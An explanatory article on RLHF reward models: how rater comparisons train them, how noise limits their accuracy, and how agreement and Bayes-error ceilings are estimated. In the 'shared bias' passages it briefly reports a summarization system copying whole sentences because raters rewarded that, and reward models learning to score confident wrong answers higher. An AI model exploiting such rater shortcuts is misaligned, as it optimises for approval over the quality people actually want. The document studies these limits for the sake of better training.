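# How far human ratings can be predicted from content, and how rater noise limits learned reward models

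## How human ratings become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. People called raters compare the system's outputs. A second program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which outputs people approve of. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a single number, the reward, which stands for human approval. Further training then shifts the system toward outputs that the reward model scores highly.

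*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train game-playing programs and simulated robots from contractors' choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text, and the method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside training on example answers and training on problems whose solutions a program can check. Human preferences are mostly used for qualities that those two don't settle, such as tone and style.

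### From one choice to a trained system

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a Reddit post in which a 20-year-old man asks for advice about a first date at the beach. A rater reads the post and two machine-written summaries, then picks the better summary. Summary A mentions the girl he met a few days ago and includes his questions about what to bring and do. Summary B leaves out the girl but mentions a bicycle ride, his nerves and that this is his first date ever. Suppose the rater picks B.

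Her preference label records that, for this post, she chose B and rejected A. It doesn't include her reason, and usually doesn't include how close the decision was. Some rating forms ask how strong the preference is, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost all developers reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Labels can also come in batches. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

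To build the reward model, developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which gives the probabilities of the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. They feed in the post followed by a summary and use the number at the final token (a word or part of a word). *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard method, with labels from people, a language model prompted to judge, or both.

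A rule published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 connects the rewards to the choices. For a prompt x and answers A and B, the Bradley-Terry model is:

P(rater prefers B to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers B to A is found by subtracting A's reward from B's and passing the difference through the logistic function σ, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on this difference, called the reward margin. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set the average reward of the human-written summaries to zero.

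*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) places the rule among random utility models. Each answer's total is its hidden reward plus a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, and the rater picks the answer with the larger total. The better answer wins 73% of the time when the margin between the hidden rewards is 1 and 62% of the time when it is 0.5, and with no margin each answer wins 50% of the time. Because of this noise, these percentages are also the highest accuracy that any model, even one using the exact true rewards, can expect when predicting single labels.

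Bradley-Terry may overstate how accurate raters are, because it assumes the chance of picking the worse answer falls toward zero as the margin grows, whereas people also make mistakes on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Under that assumption, raters pick the better answer about 71% of the time at a margin of 1, and no more than 95% of the time at any margin.

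Training turns the formula around and looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For one label, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose a rater prefers B to A. If the reward model gives both equal rewards, the loss on her label is 0.69. If it gives B a reward 1 higher than A's, the loss falls to 0.31. If she had picked A instead, the loss at that same margin would have been 1.31, so a confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than a confident correct one lowers it. Each training step adjusts the reward model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss, which for this label means raising B's reward relative to A's.

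*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimizing the loss over many labels matches the predicted probabilities to the shares of raters who chose each answer. If 73 of 100 raters pick B, the loss is lowest when B's reward is almost exactly 1 higher than the other answer's. If all 100 pick B, no finite margin is best, so the loss keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Some disagreement is therefore useful because it shows how much better B is. But developers seldom have 100 raters for a pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to several raters. For the others, the reward model had to infer the strength of the preference from similar prompts and answers.

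Once the reward model is ready, the raters drop out of the loop. The AI system writes a new summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring summaries more likely, a small step at a time. Stiennon and colleagues maximized not the bare reward but

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the system now gives to summary y, π₀(y|x) is the probability before this stage began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that has become ten times as likely as it was costs 2.3β. The penalty keeps the system's output varied, and close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. It matters because the reward model has to judge far more text than the raters ever did: Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes against reward models that had learned summarization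 from at most 60,000 labels.

### Three sources of disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one reward, the same for every rater, and treats any variation in ratings that the rewards don't explain as chance. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. The unexplained variation can have at least three different sources.

Random error is variation that would not recur if the same rater judged the same pair again. The rater of the beach summaries might pick B on Monday and A a week later, because the two are close and she noticed a different detail. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read and found that those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with each other more often. This gives some indirect support for the idea that choices between close answers are nearly random, although a rater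 may also hesitate because she wants two things that conflict.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found no separate cluster of inconsistent raters whom a developer could dismiss. For each rater in a dataset of harm judgements, the study compared the spread of ratings within a theme with a random baseline for that rater. Most raters were more consistent than their baseline, but consistency varied along a continuum. The measure is rough, since two items on the same theme can deserve different ratings.

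A stable difference is a disagreement that persists because raters want different things, and neither is mistaken. For example, one rater prefers a bulleted list, another prefers the same content in paragraphs, and each would make the same choice next week. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disputed pairs from two preference datasets by hand and found many such cases, including disagreements over format and how a system should refuse a request.

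Shared bias is a tendency, common to many raters, to reward something other than what the rating is meant to measure. Ziegler and colleagues found it when they trained a system to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They had told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries but not to penalize copying, and the system copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts, and they preferred a simple rule that copied the first three sentences for 97%. The researchers saw a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what raters had judged, and suggested that some raters checked mainly for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Each preference was the majority vote of three raters, so voting had not removed the problem.

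Averaging ratings reduces random error because raters slip independently, and slips in opposite directions cancel. At a margin of 1, a single rater picks the better answer 73% of the time, a majority of three 82%, and a majority of five 88%. Averaging does not correct errors that raters share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the trap of answers that are confident and wrong. If 70% of raters fall for such an answer, a majority of five will fall for it 84% of the time. More raters of the same kind make the wrong label more certain, and only a different kind of rating, by experts or with time to check the facts, would expose it. When raters' preferences differ in a stable way, extra raters only measure the split more exactly. If 60% of readers like lists, a thousand raters will show that about 60% do, and a majority label will then discard the preference of the other 40%.

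Single labels do not show which of these produced them. If 60% of people always choose the list and the rest never do, the mix of labels is the same as if every person chose the list 60% of the time. Bradley-Terry fits a margin of about 0.4 in both cases. The effect of each kind of error on the learned reward depends on more than the size of the error.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) regressed overall scores on ten types of error and found that refusals weighed most heavily, and factual errors and inconsistencies much less. This weighting is a shared bias if the score is supposed to put truth first, but it may be appropriate if the score is supposed to record how satisfied people are.

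### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Researchers use several measures, and the same data can score well on one and poorly on another. This example uses invented counts for 100 pairs, each with one answer from an old system and one from a new system.

| | Rater 2 picks new | Rater 2 picks old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks new | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater 1 picks old | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

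The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the two raters make the same choice: 60 + 15, or 75%. But both raters favour the new system, and two people who picked at random in these proportions would often coincide. They would both say "new" in 0.70 × 0.75 of the pairs and both say "old" in 0.30 × 0.25, which makes 60% in all. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieve:

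κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For this table, alpha is 0.376. Alpha can also handle many raters, missing ratings and graded scales, on which a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

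Correcting for chance agreement matters when studies give raters different numbers of options. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when they picked the best of four texts, and the researchers on the later summarization project agreed 73% of the time when they picked between two. Guessing would produce 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two, so the corrected figures are nearly the same, at 0.47 and 0.46.

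Correlation is no substitute for either coefficient, because it ignores whether one rater scores everything higher than another. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of benchmarks for emotionally expressive generation, at first reported low but positive agreement among three raters whose scores correlated with each other at 0.17 to 0.18. But the raters' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.35, and Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such differences, was 0.014.

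Accuracy is the share of labels that a predictor gets right. If a reward model replaces Rater 2 in the table, its accuracy at predicting Rater 1 is 75%, but a program that always answered "new" would score 70%. AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms) is less easily inflated by favouring the more common answer. It is the chance that the reward model's margin in favour of the new system is larger for a random pair in which the rater chose the new system than for a random pair in which she chose the old, with ties counting half. Always answering "new" gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The model in the table gets 0.68 if only its picks are available. Its actual margins, which also rank the pairs within each column, could raise or lower that figure.

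In Ouyang and colleagues' project, raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied the training labels with 72.4% accuracy. That accuracy could be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how much of a choice is explained by the text and how much by the rater. So one question is how accurately a person or program can predict human approval from the content of an answer. The other is which errors in the labels matter less as labels accumulate, and which ones the reward model learns as part of the reward.

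## How to calculate the highest accuracy that noisy labels allow

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted their raters' choices about as often as the raters agreed with one another, which was about 73% of the time. A model can sometimes predict a rater's choices better than another rater can, so this agreement rate is compatible with any accuracy ceiling from 73% to 84%. The models may have been anywhere from almost at the ceiling to about 11 percentage points below it.

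The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach against a given kind of label. It is below 100% because of label noise, which in this section means any difference between a rater's choice and the choice most raters would make. Label noise includes random error and stable differences between raters, but not shared bias, because a predictor can learn that.

### Predicting a choice between two answers

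Suppose a share p of raters would choose answer A in a given pair, and the rest would choose B. A predictor that sees only the prompt and the two answers has to make one guess about a rater it knows nothing about. The guess "A" is right with probability p and the guess "B" with probability 1 − p, so the best strategy is to name the more popular answer. Over a whole dataset this gives:

accuracy ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

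The error that remains, the average of min(p, 1 − p), is the Bayes error. Two raters agree when both choose A, which has probability p², or when both choose B, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement rate = average of [p² + (1 − p)²]

If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the best predictor of a rater's choice always picks A and is right 80% of the time. Two raters agree only 68% of the time, because the second rater picks B one time in five and then usually disagrees with the first. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward margin of 1 gives a highest possible accuracy of 73% and an agreement rate of 61%.

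To find which ceilings fit a given agreement rate, let m be the larger of the two shares in a pair. The pair's ceiling is then m, and its agreement rate is m² + (1 − m)². Because 1 − m is never larger than m, the agreement rate is at most m² + m(1 − m), which equals m. So the ceiling is never below the agreement rate, and the two are equal only if the raters are unanimous (m = 1) or evenly split (m = 0.5).

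For the upper end, write a for the pair's agreement rate and solve for m, which gives m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. This curve flattens as a rises, so pairs with unusually high agreement add less to the average ceiling than pairs with unusually low agreement take away. For a fixed average agreement rate A, the ceiling is therefore highest when every pair has the same agreement rate:

A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

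With A = 0.73, the upper end of this range applies if all pairs are equally hard and 84% of raters choose the same answer in each. The lower end applies if raters are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%.

| | All pairs equally hard | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% |
| Ceiling for one rater's label | 84% | 73% |
| Ceiling for the majority label of three raters | 93% | 73% |
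| Ceiling for the majority label of five raters | 97% | 73% |
| Three raters are unanimous | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Four raters split two against two | 11% | 20% |

Taking the majority vote of several raters helps a great deal when all pairs are equally hard, because each pair has a more popular answer, and that answer is more likely to win when there are more votes. Voting doesn't help on pairs where each rater's choice is a coin flip, because the majority of three coin flips is as unpredictable as a single flip.

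A developer can't determine from the agreement rate alone which of these datasets she has, and adding a third rater to each pair doesn't help. The chance that two raters agree is 1 − 2p(1 − p), and the chance that three are unanimous is 1 − 3p(1 − p), so both depend on the same average of p(1 − p). She needs at least four raters per pair to distinguish the datasets, because four raters split evenly almost twice as often when half the pairs are coin flips. Real datasets probably lie between the extremes, with some obvious pairs, some very close ones and many in the middle.

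This derivation assumes a choice between two options, independent raters from one population, and a predictor with access to all the information the raters have. Agreement between raters can exceed the ceiling if they have information that the predictor lacks, such as an image or the results of a web search, or if they copy one another.

### Human agreement is not an upper limit

Agreement between raters isn't necessarily an upper bound on a classifier's performance, though researchers have often assumed it is. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) took as its main hypothesis that agreement approximates such a bound. Its classifiers for Albanian and Spanish tweets did barely better than chance, and their scores were very close to the agreement between the raters. But label noise lowers both numbers, so finding both low doesn't show that one limits the other.

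The assumption persists in recent work. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models labelled the outcomes of scientific questions as, for example, "answered" or "not addressed". The people agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17, which the paper describes as a cap on everything else. Yet every model agreed with the expert rater more closely than that. This is possible because a predictor can agree with a rater more closely than two raters agree with each other. For a balanced choice between two labels, for example, a kappa of 0.17 between raters would allow the best predictor a kappa of about 0.41 with a single rater. There was still good reason to distrust the study's labels, because a standard that people can't reproduce is a poor one for comparing models.

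Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the assumption with simulations. Their models could agree with raters more than the raters agreed with each other, and this was especially likely when the raters were noisy and applied different underlying rules. This matches the derivation, since a model trained on many raters can learn the most common response, while each rater's labels also reflect her own mistakes and preferences.

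Measurements on real data support this, although the comparisons are not always fair. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 11 language models reproduced human judgements from 20 datasets. Where several people had rated the same items, it estimated a human "upper bound" from how well single raters matched the combined ratings. This bound measures a typical rater's performance, so a model can exceed it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did so on ratings of generated recipes, with a correlation of 0.78 against a bound of 0.65. On most of the other datasets the models fell short, often by a wide margin. For graded ratings of the Persona Chat dialogues, GPT-4o reached 0.22 against a bound of 0.61.

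*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) reports a larger gap. Four people rated 168 generated images and agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.35. A model judge reached a kappa of 0.73 against their majority, higher than any two people reached with each other. Part of that difference arises because the model was compared with a majority, while the people were compared with individuals. In the dataset of equally hard pairs above, a person who agrees with another person 73% of the time would agree with the majority of three others 79% of the time.

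*Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) avoided this problem by treating its classifier as one more rater. Adding the classifier's labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.68 to 0.73 for the indicator on which the human raters agreed least, and lowered it slightly for two others. A classifier can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other on one quality and less on another, even in the same texts.

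All of these studies ask how well a model matches people. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, asked instead how often people and models match a true answer that nobody has observed. If two raters are both right, they must agree. So if one rater's being right makes the other at least as likely to be right, their agreement rate can't be lower than the product of their accuracies. For two equally accurate raters this means:

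accuracy ≤ √(agreement rate)

Two raters who are each right 85% of the time can therefore agree on 73% of items, and a model that is right 90% of the time would be more accurate than either of them.

To apply this, Xu and colleagues also needed a lower limit on the model's accuracy. They used its agreement with the combined human label, assuming that where that label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they estimated that the average rater was right at most 88% of the time, or 90% by a stricter calculation, while the best model scored 92%. Models also exceeded the human limit when sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but not when sorting them into five grades.

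The method's weak point is its assumption about mistakes. The researchers checked it on two tasks of 100 images each that asked people to find the most common colour or shape, so the true answer could be found by counting. A reward model learns from raters' own choices, and if they share a bias, it will probably repeat their mistakes. Its agreement with the majority label may then be higher than its accuracy, and the method would count the bias as superhuman performance.

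Human performance may also be a practical limit on accuracy. Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, argued that a classifier that beats a reasonable simulation of a human rater may only have learned noise in the dataset. He simulated raters on 343 web pages that people had labelled as controversial or not. The median AUC of the simulated raters ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on how he modelled disagreement, and the best published classifier had reached 0.86. Foley concluded that nobody should believe higher scores on this dataset without more labels.

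His warning makes sense for a small dataset that researchers have used repeatedly, since some of their gains will come from fitting chance patterns in the data. But the simulation doesn't work as a ceiling. Its score of 0.89 comes from a simulated person who picks one of the labels that a page received, and that pick is tested against the page's average label. A program that predicted the average would score 1. The model based only on the overall agreement rate gave a ceiling that was too low, 0.64, when the original classifier for this task had already achieved 0.74.

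### Predicting ratings on a scale

Many datasets contain scores, such as 1 to 5, instead of choices. For these, the usual measure of success is correlation, and its ceiling depends on the reliability of the ratings. Each rating can be modeled as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average that the whole population of raters would give. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance of the ratings. If errors are independent, it is also the expected correlation between two raters.

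In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for how unreliable measurements weaken, or attenuate, a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

A predictor that always gives the same score to the same answer has a reliability of 1. Errors in the human ratings add to their spread but are uncorrelated with the predictor's scores, so they lower the correlation between the two. Even if the predictor matches every true score exactly, its correlation with the ratings can't exceed the square root of their reliability. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.5, that ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71. Two raters correlate with each other at only 0.5, so a model can predict a rater's ratings better than another rater can.

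Averaging several ratings of the same answer raises the ceiling. The mean of k ratings keeps all the variance of the true scores but only 1/k of the error variance. This leads to the Spearman-Brown formula, where ρ is the reliability of a single rating:

reliability of the mean of k ratings = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 and four raters, reliability rises to 0.8, and a perfect predictor would correlate with the mean at √0.8, or 0.89. With ten raters, that correlation would be 0.95. Researchers can also divide a reward model's observed correlation by this maximum to estimate its correlation with the true scores. If a model correlates at 0.60 with the mean of four such ratings, the estimate is 0.60 / 0.89, or 0.67.

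The formula for choices contains the same square root, with 2A − 1 in place of reliability. When both answers are equally popular overall, 2A − 1 is the agreement rate corrected for chance.

Reliability depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on the raters. Suppose the true scores and the errors have equal variance, which gives a reliability of 0.5. If a developer then collects ratings only for good answers, and the variance of the true scores falls to a quarter of its earlier value, reliability drops to 0.2 and the ceiling on correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.45. An equally good predictor of quality would look much worse, even though the raters are as careful as before. It would be a mistake to compare correlations from two datasets without checking how much the true scores vary in each.

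### Estimating a ceiling from a few raters

The formulas for choices use p, the share of all raters who would choose A, but a dataset contains only the choices of a few. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating the Bayes error directly from soft labels, which record the fraction of raters who chose each option. Their method takes the smaller fraction for each item and averages these over all items. It needs neither a trained model nor the items themselves, and its estimate is right on average if the fractions are exact.

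The estimate is biased downward when the fractions come from only a few raters. If the whole population splits evenly on a pair, the Bayes error is 50%. Three raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives an estimate of one third. The average estimate is 25%, half the true value. With five raters it is 31%, and with fifty it is 44%. The bias arises because the method counts chance majorities in a small sample as real preferences.

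The direct method overestimates the ceiling for both datasets with 73% agreement. Their true ceilings are 84% and 73%, but with three raters per pair the method gives 86.5% for both. With five raters, it gives 85% and 83%. With fifty, it still gives 76% for the second dataset. Someone who relied on three raters would think that a model with 73% accuracy on that dataset was far from its limit, when it could not improve.

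Ishida and colleagues showed that the bias disappears if the researcher also knows which option most people would choose for each item. She can then average the fraction of raters who chose the other option, even on items where those raters happened to be the majority, and chance errors cancel out. This requirement is hard to meet for preference data, because the developer is usually trying to find out which answer is more popular.

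Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, showed that the direct method does not overestimate the Bayes error on average, so its average estimate of the ceiling is never too low. With m raters per item, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for items on which most people agree, but only in proportion to 1/√m for items close to an even split. Four times as many raters would therefore cut the bias to about a quarter for clear items, but only to about half for nearly even ones.

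This made a great difference for a dataset of 10,000 small photographs, each with labels from about 50 people, where the task was to tell animals from other things. The earlier theory limited the bias only to 0.557, which is useless because the error rate being estimated can't exceed 0.5. Ushio and colleagues reduced the limit to 0.0028. They could do this because a model had already classified the photographs with an error of 0.05%, which proves that nearly all of them are easy. Preference datasets contain many close pairs and seldom have 50 raters for each, so the theory gives a much weaker guarantee for them.

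Soft labels can also be wrong in ways that more raters won't fix. For example, a doctor may be systematically too cautious when she states her confidence in a diagnosis. Calibration corrects this by adjusting the stated probabilities until they match how often the outcome occurs, so that the outcome occurs in 70% of the cases with a stated probability of 70%. But Ushio and colleagues proved that calibrated labels can still give the wrong Bayes error. Suppose half of all patients have a disease and a perfect test exists, so the Bayes error is zero. A doctor who says "50%" about every patient is perfectly calibrated, but the Bayes error calculated from her answers would be 50%.

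The soft labels only need to put the cases in the right order for isotonic calibration to give an estimate that approaches the true Bayes error as the number of cases grows. The method also needs one ordinary label per case. It sorts the cases by their soft labels, then finds the probabilities that best fit the ordinary labels without decreasing along the sorted list. The researchers tested it by adding known amounts of noise to real labels and checking whether the estimated error rose as it should. Isotonic calibration was among the three most accurate of ten methods on five of six datasets, while some widely used alternatives did badly.

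On some preference-data forms, raters also record how strongly they prefer the chosen answer. These strength ratings could serve as soft labels, with the chosen answer as the ordinary label. This would work only if stronger ratings corresponded to wider agreement across the population. A rater who calls every preference strong would disturb the ordering of comparisons by agreement.

### How far the estimates can differ

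Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much the conclusion depends on these technical choices. The main dataset, GoEmotions, contains nearly 58,000 short texts, labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 raters each. Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes and used a public classifier that disagreed with a randomly chosen rater 38.8% of the time. Inoshita wanted to know how much of this error was irreducible, meaning that no classifier could have avoided it.

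Treating the raters' fractions as the true label probabilities gave an estimated Bayes error of 25.8%. An estimator that corrects for small samples, but tends to overestimate the error, gave 39.1%. The classifier's accuracy was 13 points below the maximum implied by the first estimate and slightly above the maximum implied by the second. Using the same labels to estimate the maximum accuracy and test the classifier can also make the classifier look better than it is, so for the main analysis Inoshita split each text's raters into two groups, one to estimate the maximum and one to score the classifier.

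In that analysis, the irreducible share of the error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, mostly because of the choice of estimator. The 0.38 also depends on a statistical model that tries to remove careless labelling, and without that model the lowest share was about 0.52. The share cannot exceed 1 if the ceiling is correct. Inoshita treats a higher value as a warning that the estimated Bayes error is too high or that test labels have leaked into training, not as evidence of a superhuman classifier.

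The most cautious combination of settings showed only that at least about a third of the classifier's error was irreducible. This lower limit applies to one set of emotion labels, and there is no reason to expect the same fraction for preferences between answers. The width of the range is more relevant to preferences, because preference datasets often have even fewer raters per item.

A simulation with a known Bayes error of 26.1% helps to explain that width. With three raters per item, the face-value method was 7.2 points too low and the estimator that overshoots was 6.4 points too high. With five raters, the errors were 4.4 and 4.0 points. A third method, which uses the whole dataset to estimate how often items are clear or contested, came within 0.3 points in both cases. However, the simulated data had the kind of structure this method assumes, so it may do worse on real ratings. The third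 method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 75 of 100 simulated datasets with three raters and in 89 of 100 with five.

Careless labelling was even harder to separate from real ambiguity. In simulations with the same number of raters as GoEmotions, the statistical model estimated that 37.5% of labels were noise when the true figure was 21.2%. It became accurate only with about 15 raters per item. The accuracy ceiling should account for this noise if the aim is to predict the next label a person will give, even if it is a mistake, but not if the aim is to learn what people would say when labelling carefully.

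### Ceilings for different raters and inputs

Even an exactly calculated accuracy ceiling applies only to a particular population of raters and to a predictor with particular inputs. According to Inoshita, it also depends on the instructions and the set of available labels, since the same text can be easy to label with one of three emotions but hard to label with one of thirty.

In Ushio and colleagues' study, two groups of raters saw different versions of the same photographs. The original labels came from people who had, in effect, seen the pictures at full size, while the roughly 50 later raters saw versions of only 32 by 32 pixels and were less certain. The Bayes error calculated from the later raters' uncertainty was higher than the actual error of a good image classifier on the original labels. That would be impossible if both figures referred to the same task, but the estimate referred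 to a harder one. The same could happen if a developer calculated a ceiling from raters who skimmed the answers and then tested a reward model against experts who had read them.

Information about the rater can raise the maximum accuracy when raters differ consistently, but it can't help predict random error. If 60% of people always choose a bulleted list and the rest never do, a predictor that uses only the answers can get at most 60% of their choices right. One that also uses each person's choice from last week can get 100%. If instead every person chooses the list at random 60% of the time, the maximum is 60% even with their past choices.

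The same distinction applies to scores. If two different raters' scores correlate at 0.5, but the same rater's scores correlate at 0.8 when she rates the same answers again, then a predictor that sees only the answers can reach a correlation of at most √0.5, or 0.71, with one rater's scores, while one that also knows her tastes perfectly can reach √0.8, or 0.89. The difference is the most that personalization can add. To measure it, a developer needs repeated ratings from the same people as well as ratings from different people.

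Labels can be wrong even when the ceiling is high. If all raters prefer a wrong answer to a correct one because it sounds confident, the ceiling for that pair is 100%, and a reward model can reach it only by scoring the wrong answer higher.

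## How often raters agree with each other and with themselves

Since the early experiments with summaries, developers have had different people judge the same pair of answers. They have asked one person to judge the same pair twice much less often, although they need these repeated judgments to separate random error from stable differences between raters.

### Agreement between raters

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair of summaries, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. In the data that trained the reward models, two raters chose the same summary 72% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

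Researchers comparing two summaries agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both came from the same trained system, and about 80% when one came from an earlier system and the other from a person. Agreement was about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have brought out details that one of them had missed, but it may also have persuaded some of them to adopt a colleague's opinion, so independent judges would probably agree less often.

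Other early projects found similar rates. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Members of a second group they hired, who supplied no training labels and took no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports lower agreement, about 63%, between the company's researchers and its raters. Anthropic had mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had trained their raters to agree with the researchers and dismissed those who did worst.

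On pairs with enough labels, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority vote of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. This result can distinguish datasets with the same agreement rate, because it uses four judgements of each pair, three from raters and one from a researcher.

Suppose that the researcher is simply one more rater from the same population. If all pairs are equally hard and errors are independent, an agreement rate of 72% means that 83% of people prefer the more popular summary in each pair. The majority of three then picks that summary 92% of the time. It matches the researcher when both pick the popular summary or both pick the other one:

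0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.78

If the dataset instead consisted of unanimous pairs and coin flips, voting would not help, and the figure would stay at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the first case. But a dataset can also contain some coin flips among pairs of moderate difficulty:

| Share of pairs that are coin flips | Raters who prefer the popular summary in the other pairs | Majority of three agrees with a researcher | Ceiling for one rater's label |
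|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| 20% | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 40% | 93% | 75% | 76% |
| 56% | 100% | 72% | 72% |

A dataset in which a fifth of the pairs are coin flips would produce the observed 77%. So the result counts against the extreme mix in the last row, but it is consistent with a substantial minority of coin flips. If the 72% and 77% figures were exact, the ceiling for one rater's label would be between 80% and 82% for any mix of difficulties.

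These estimates are not exact. Stiennon and colleagues give no standard error for the rise from 72% to 77%, but the standard errors of their other agreement rates are between 2 and 4 points. Some of the error should cancel because both figures come from the same pairs. Even so, the true value of the 77% figure could plausibly be 75%, and the ceiling could then be as low as 76%. The calculation also treats the researchers as ordinary raters, although the researchers had trained the raters to agree with them.

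Stiennon and colleagues found that removing doubtful labels did not improve their reward model. Raters had recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. Less confident labels improved the model less than confident ones did, but the model was still better with them than without them. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help either. A label that is right 60% of the time still contains some information about which summary is better, and this information apparently helped the model more than the errors hurt it. The results might have been different with worse raters, since the researchers had already dismissed the poorest ones.

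Evidence from political science also shows that raters disagree more on some items than others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text classifications from 14 studies. The three researchers independently labelled 100 texts from each study using the same written rules, as did crowd workers and 13 language models. Texts that divided the researchers also tended to divide the crowd workers and the models. When the researchers clarified a set of rules that had been too vague, they agreed more often with each other and with the models. Some disagreement therefore comes from the text or the question, regardless of who answers. However, these were yes-or-no classifications, and when raters judge which answer is better, no set of rules could settle every case.

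*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 quality ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. The ratings varied much more for some answers than for others.

### The same rater, asked again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person, and the other did not. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called that answer "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better".

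Participants were judging answers to their own questions, so ignorance of the topic is an unlikely explanation. A language model had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially, but answers that differ can still be about equally useful.

The ceiling formula also applies to one person's repeated choices. When a participant repeats her earlier choice 68% of the time, even a perfect model of her tastes could predict only 68% to 80% of her choices.

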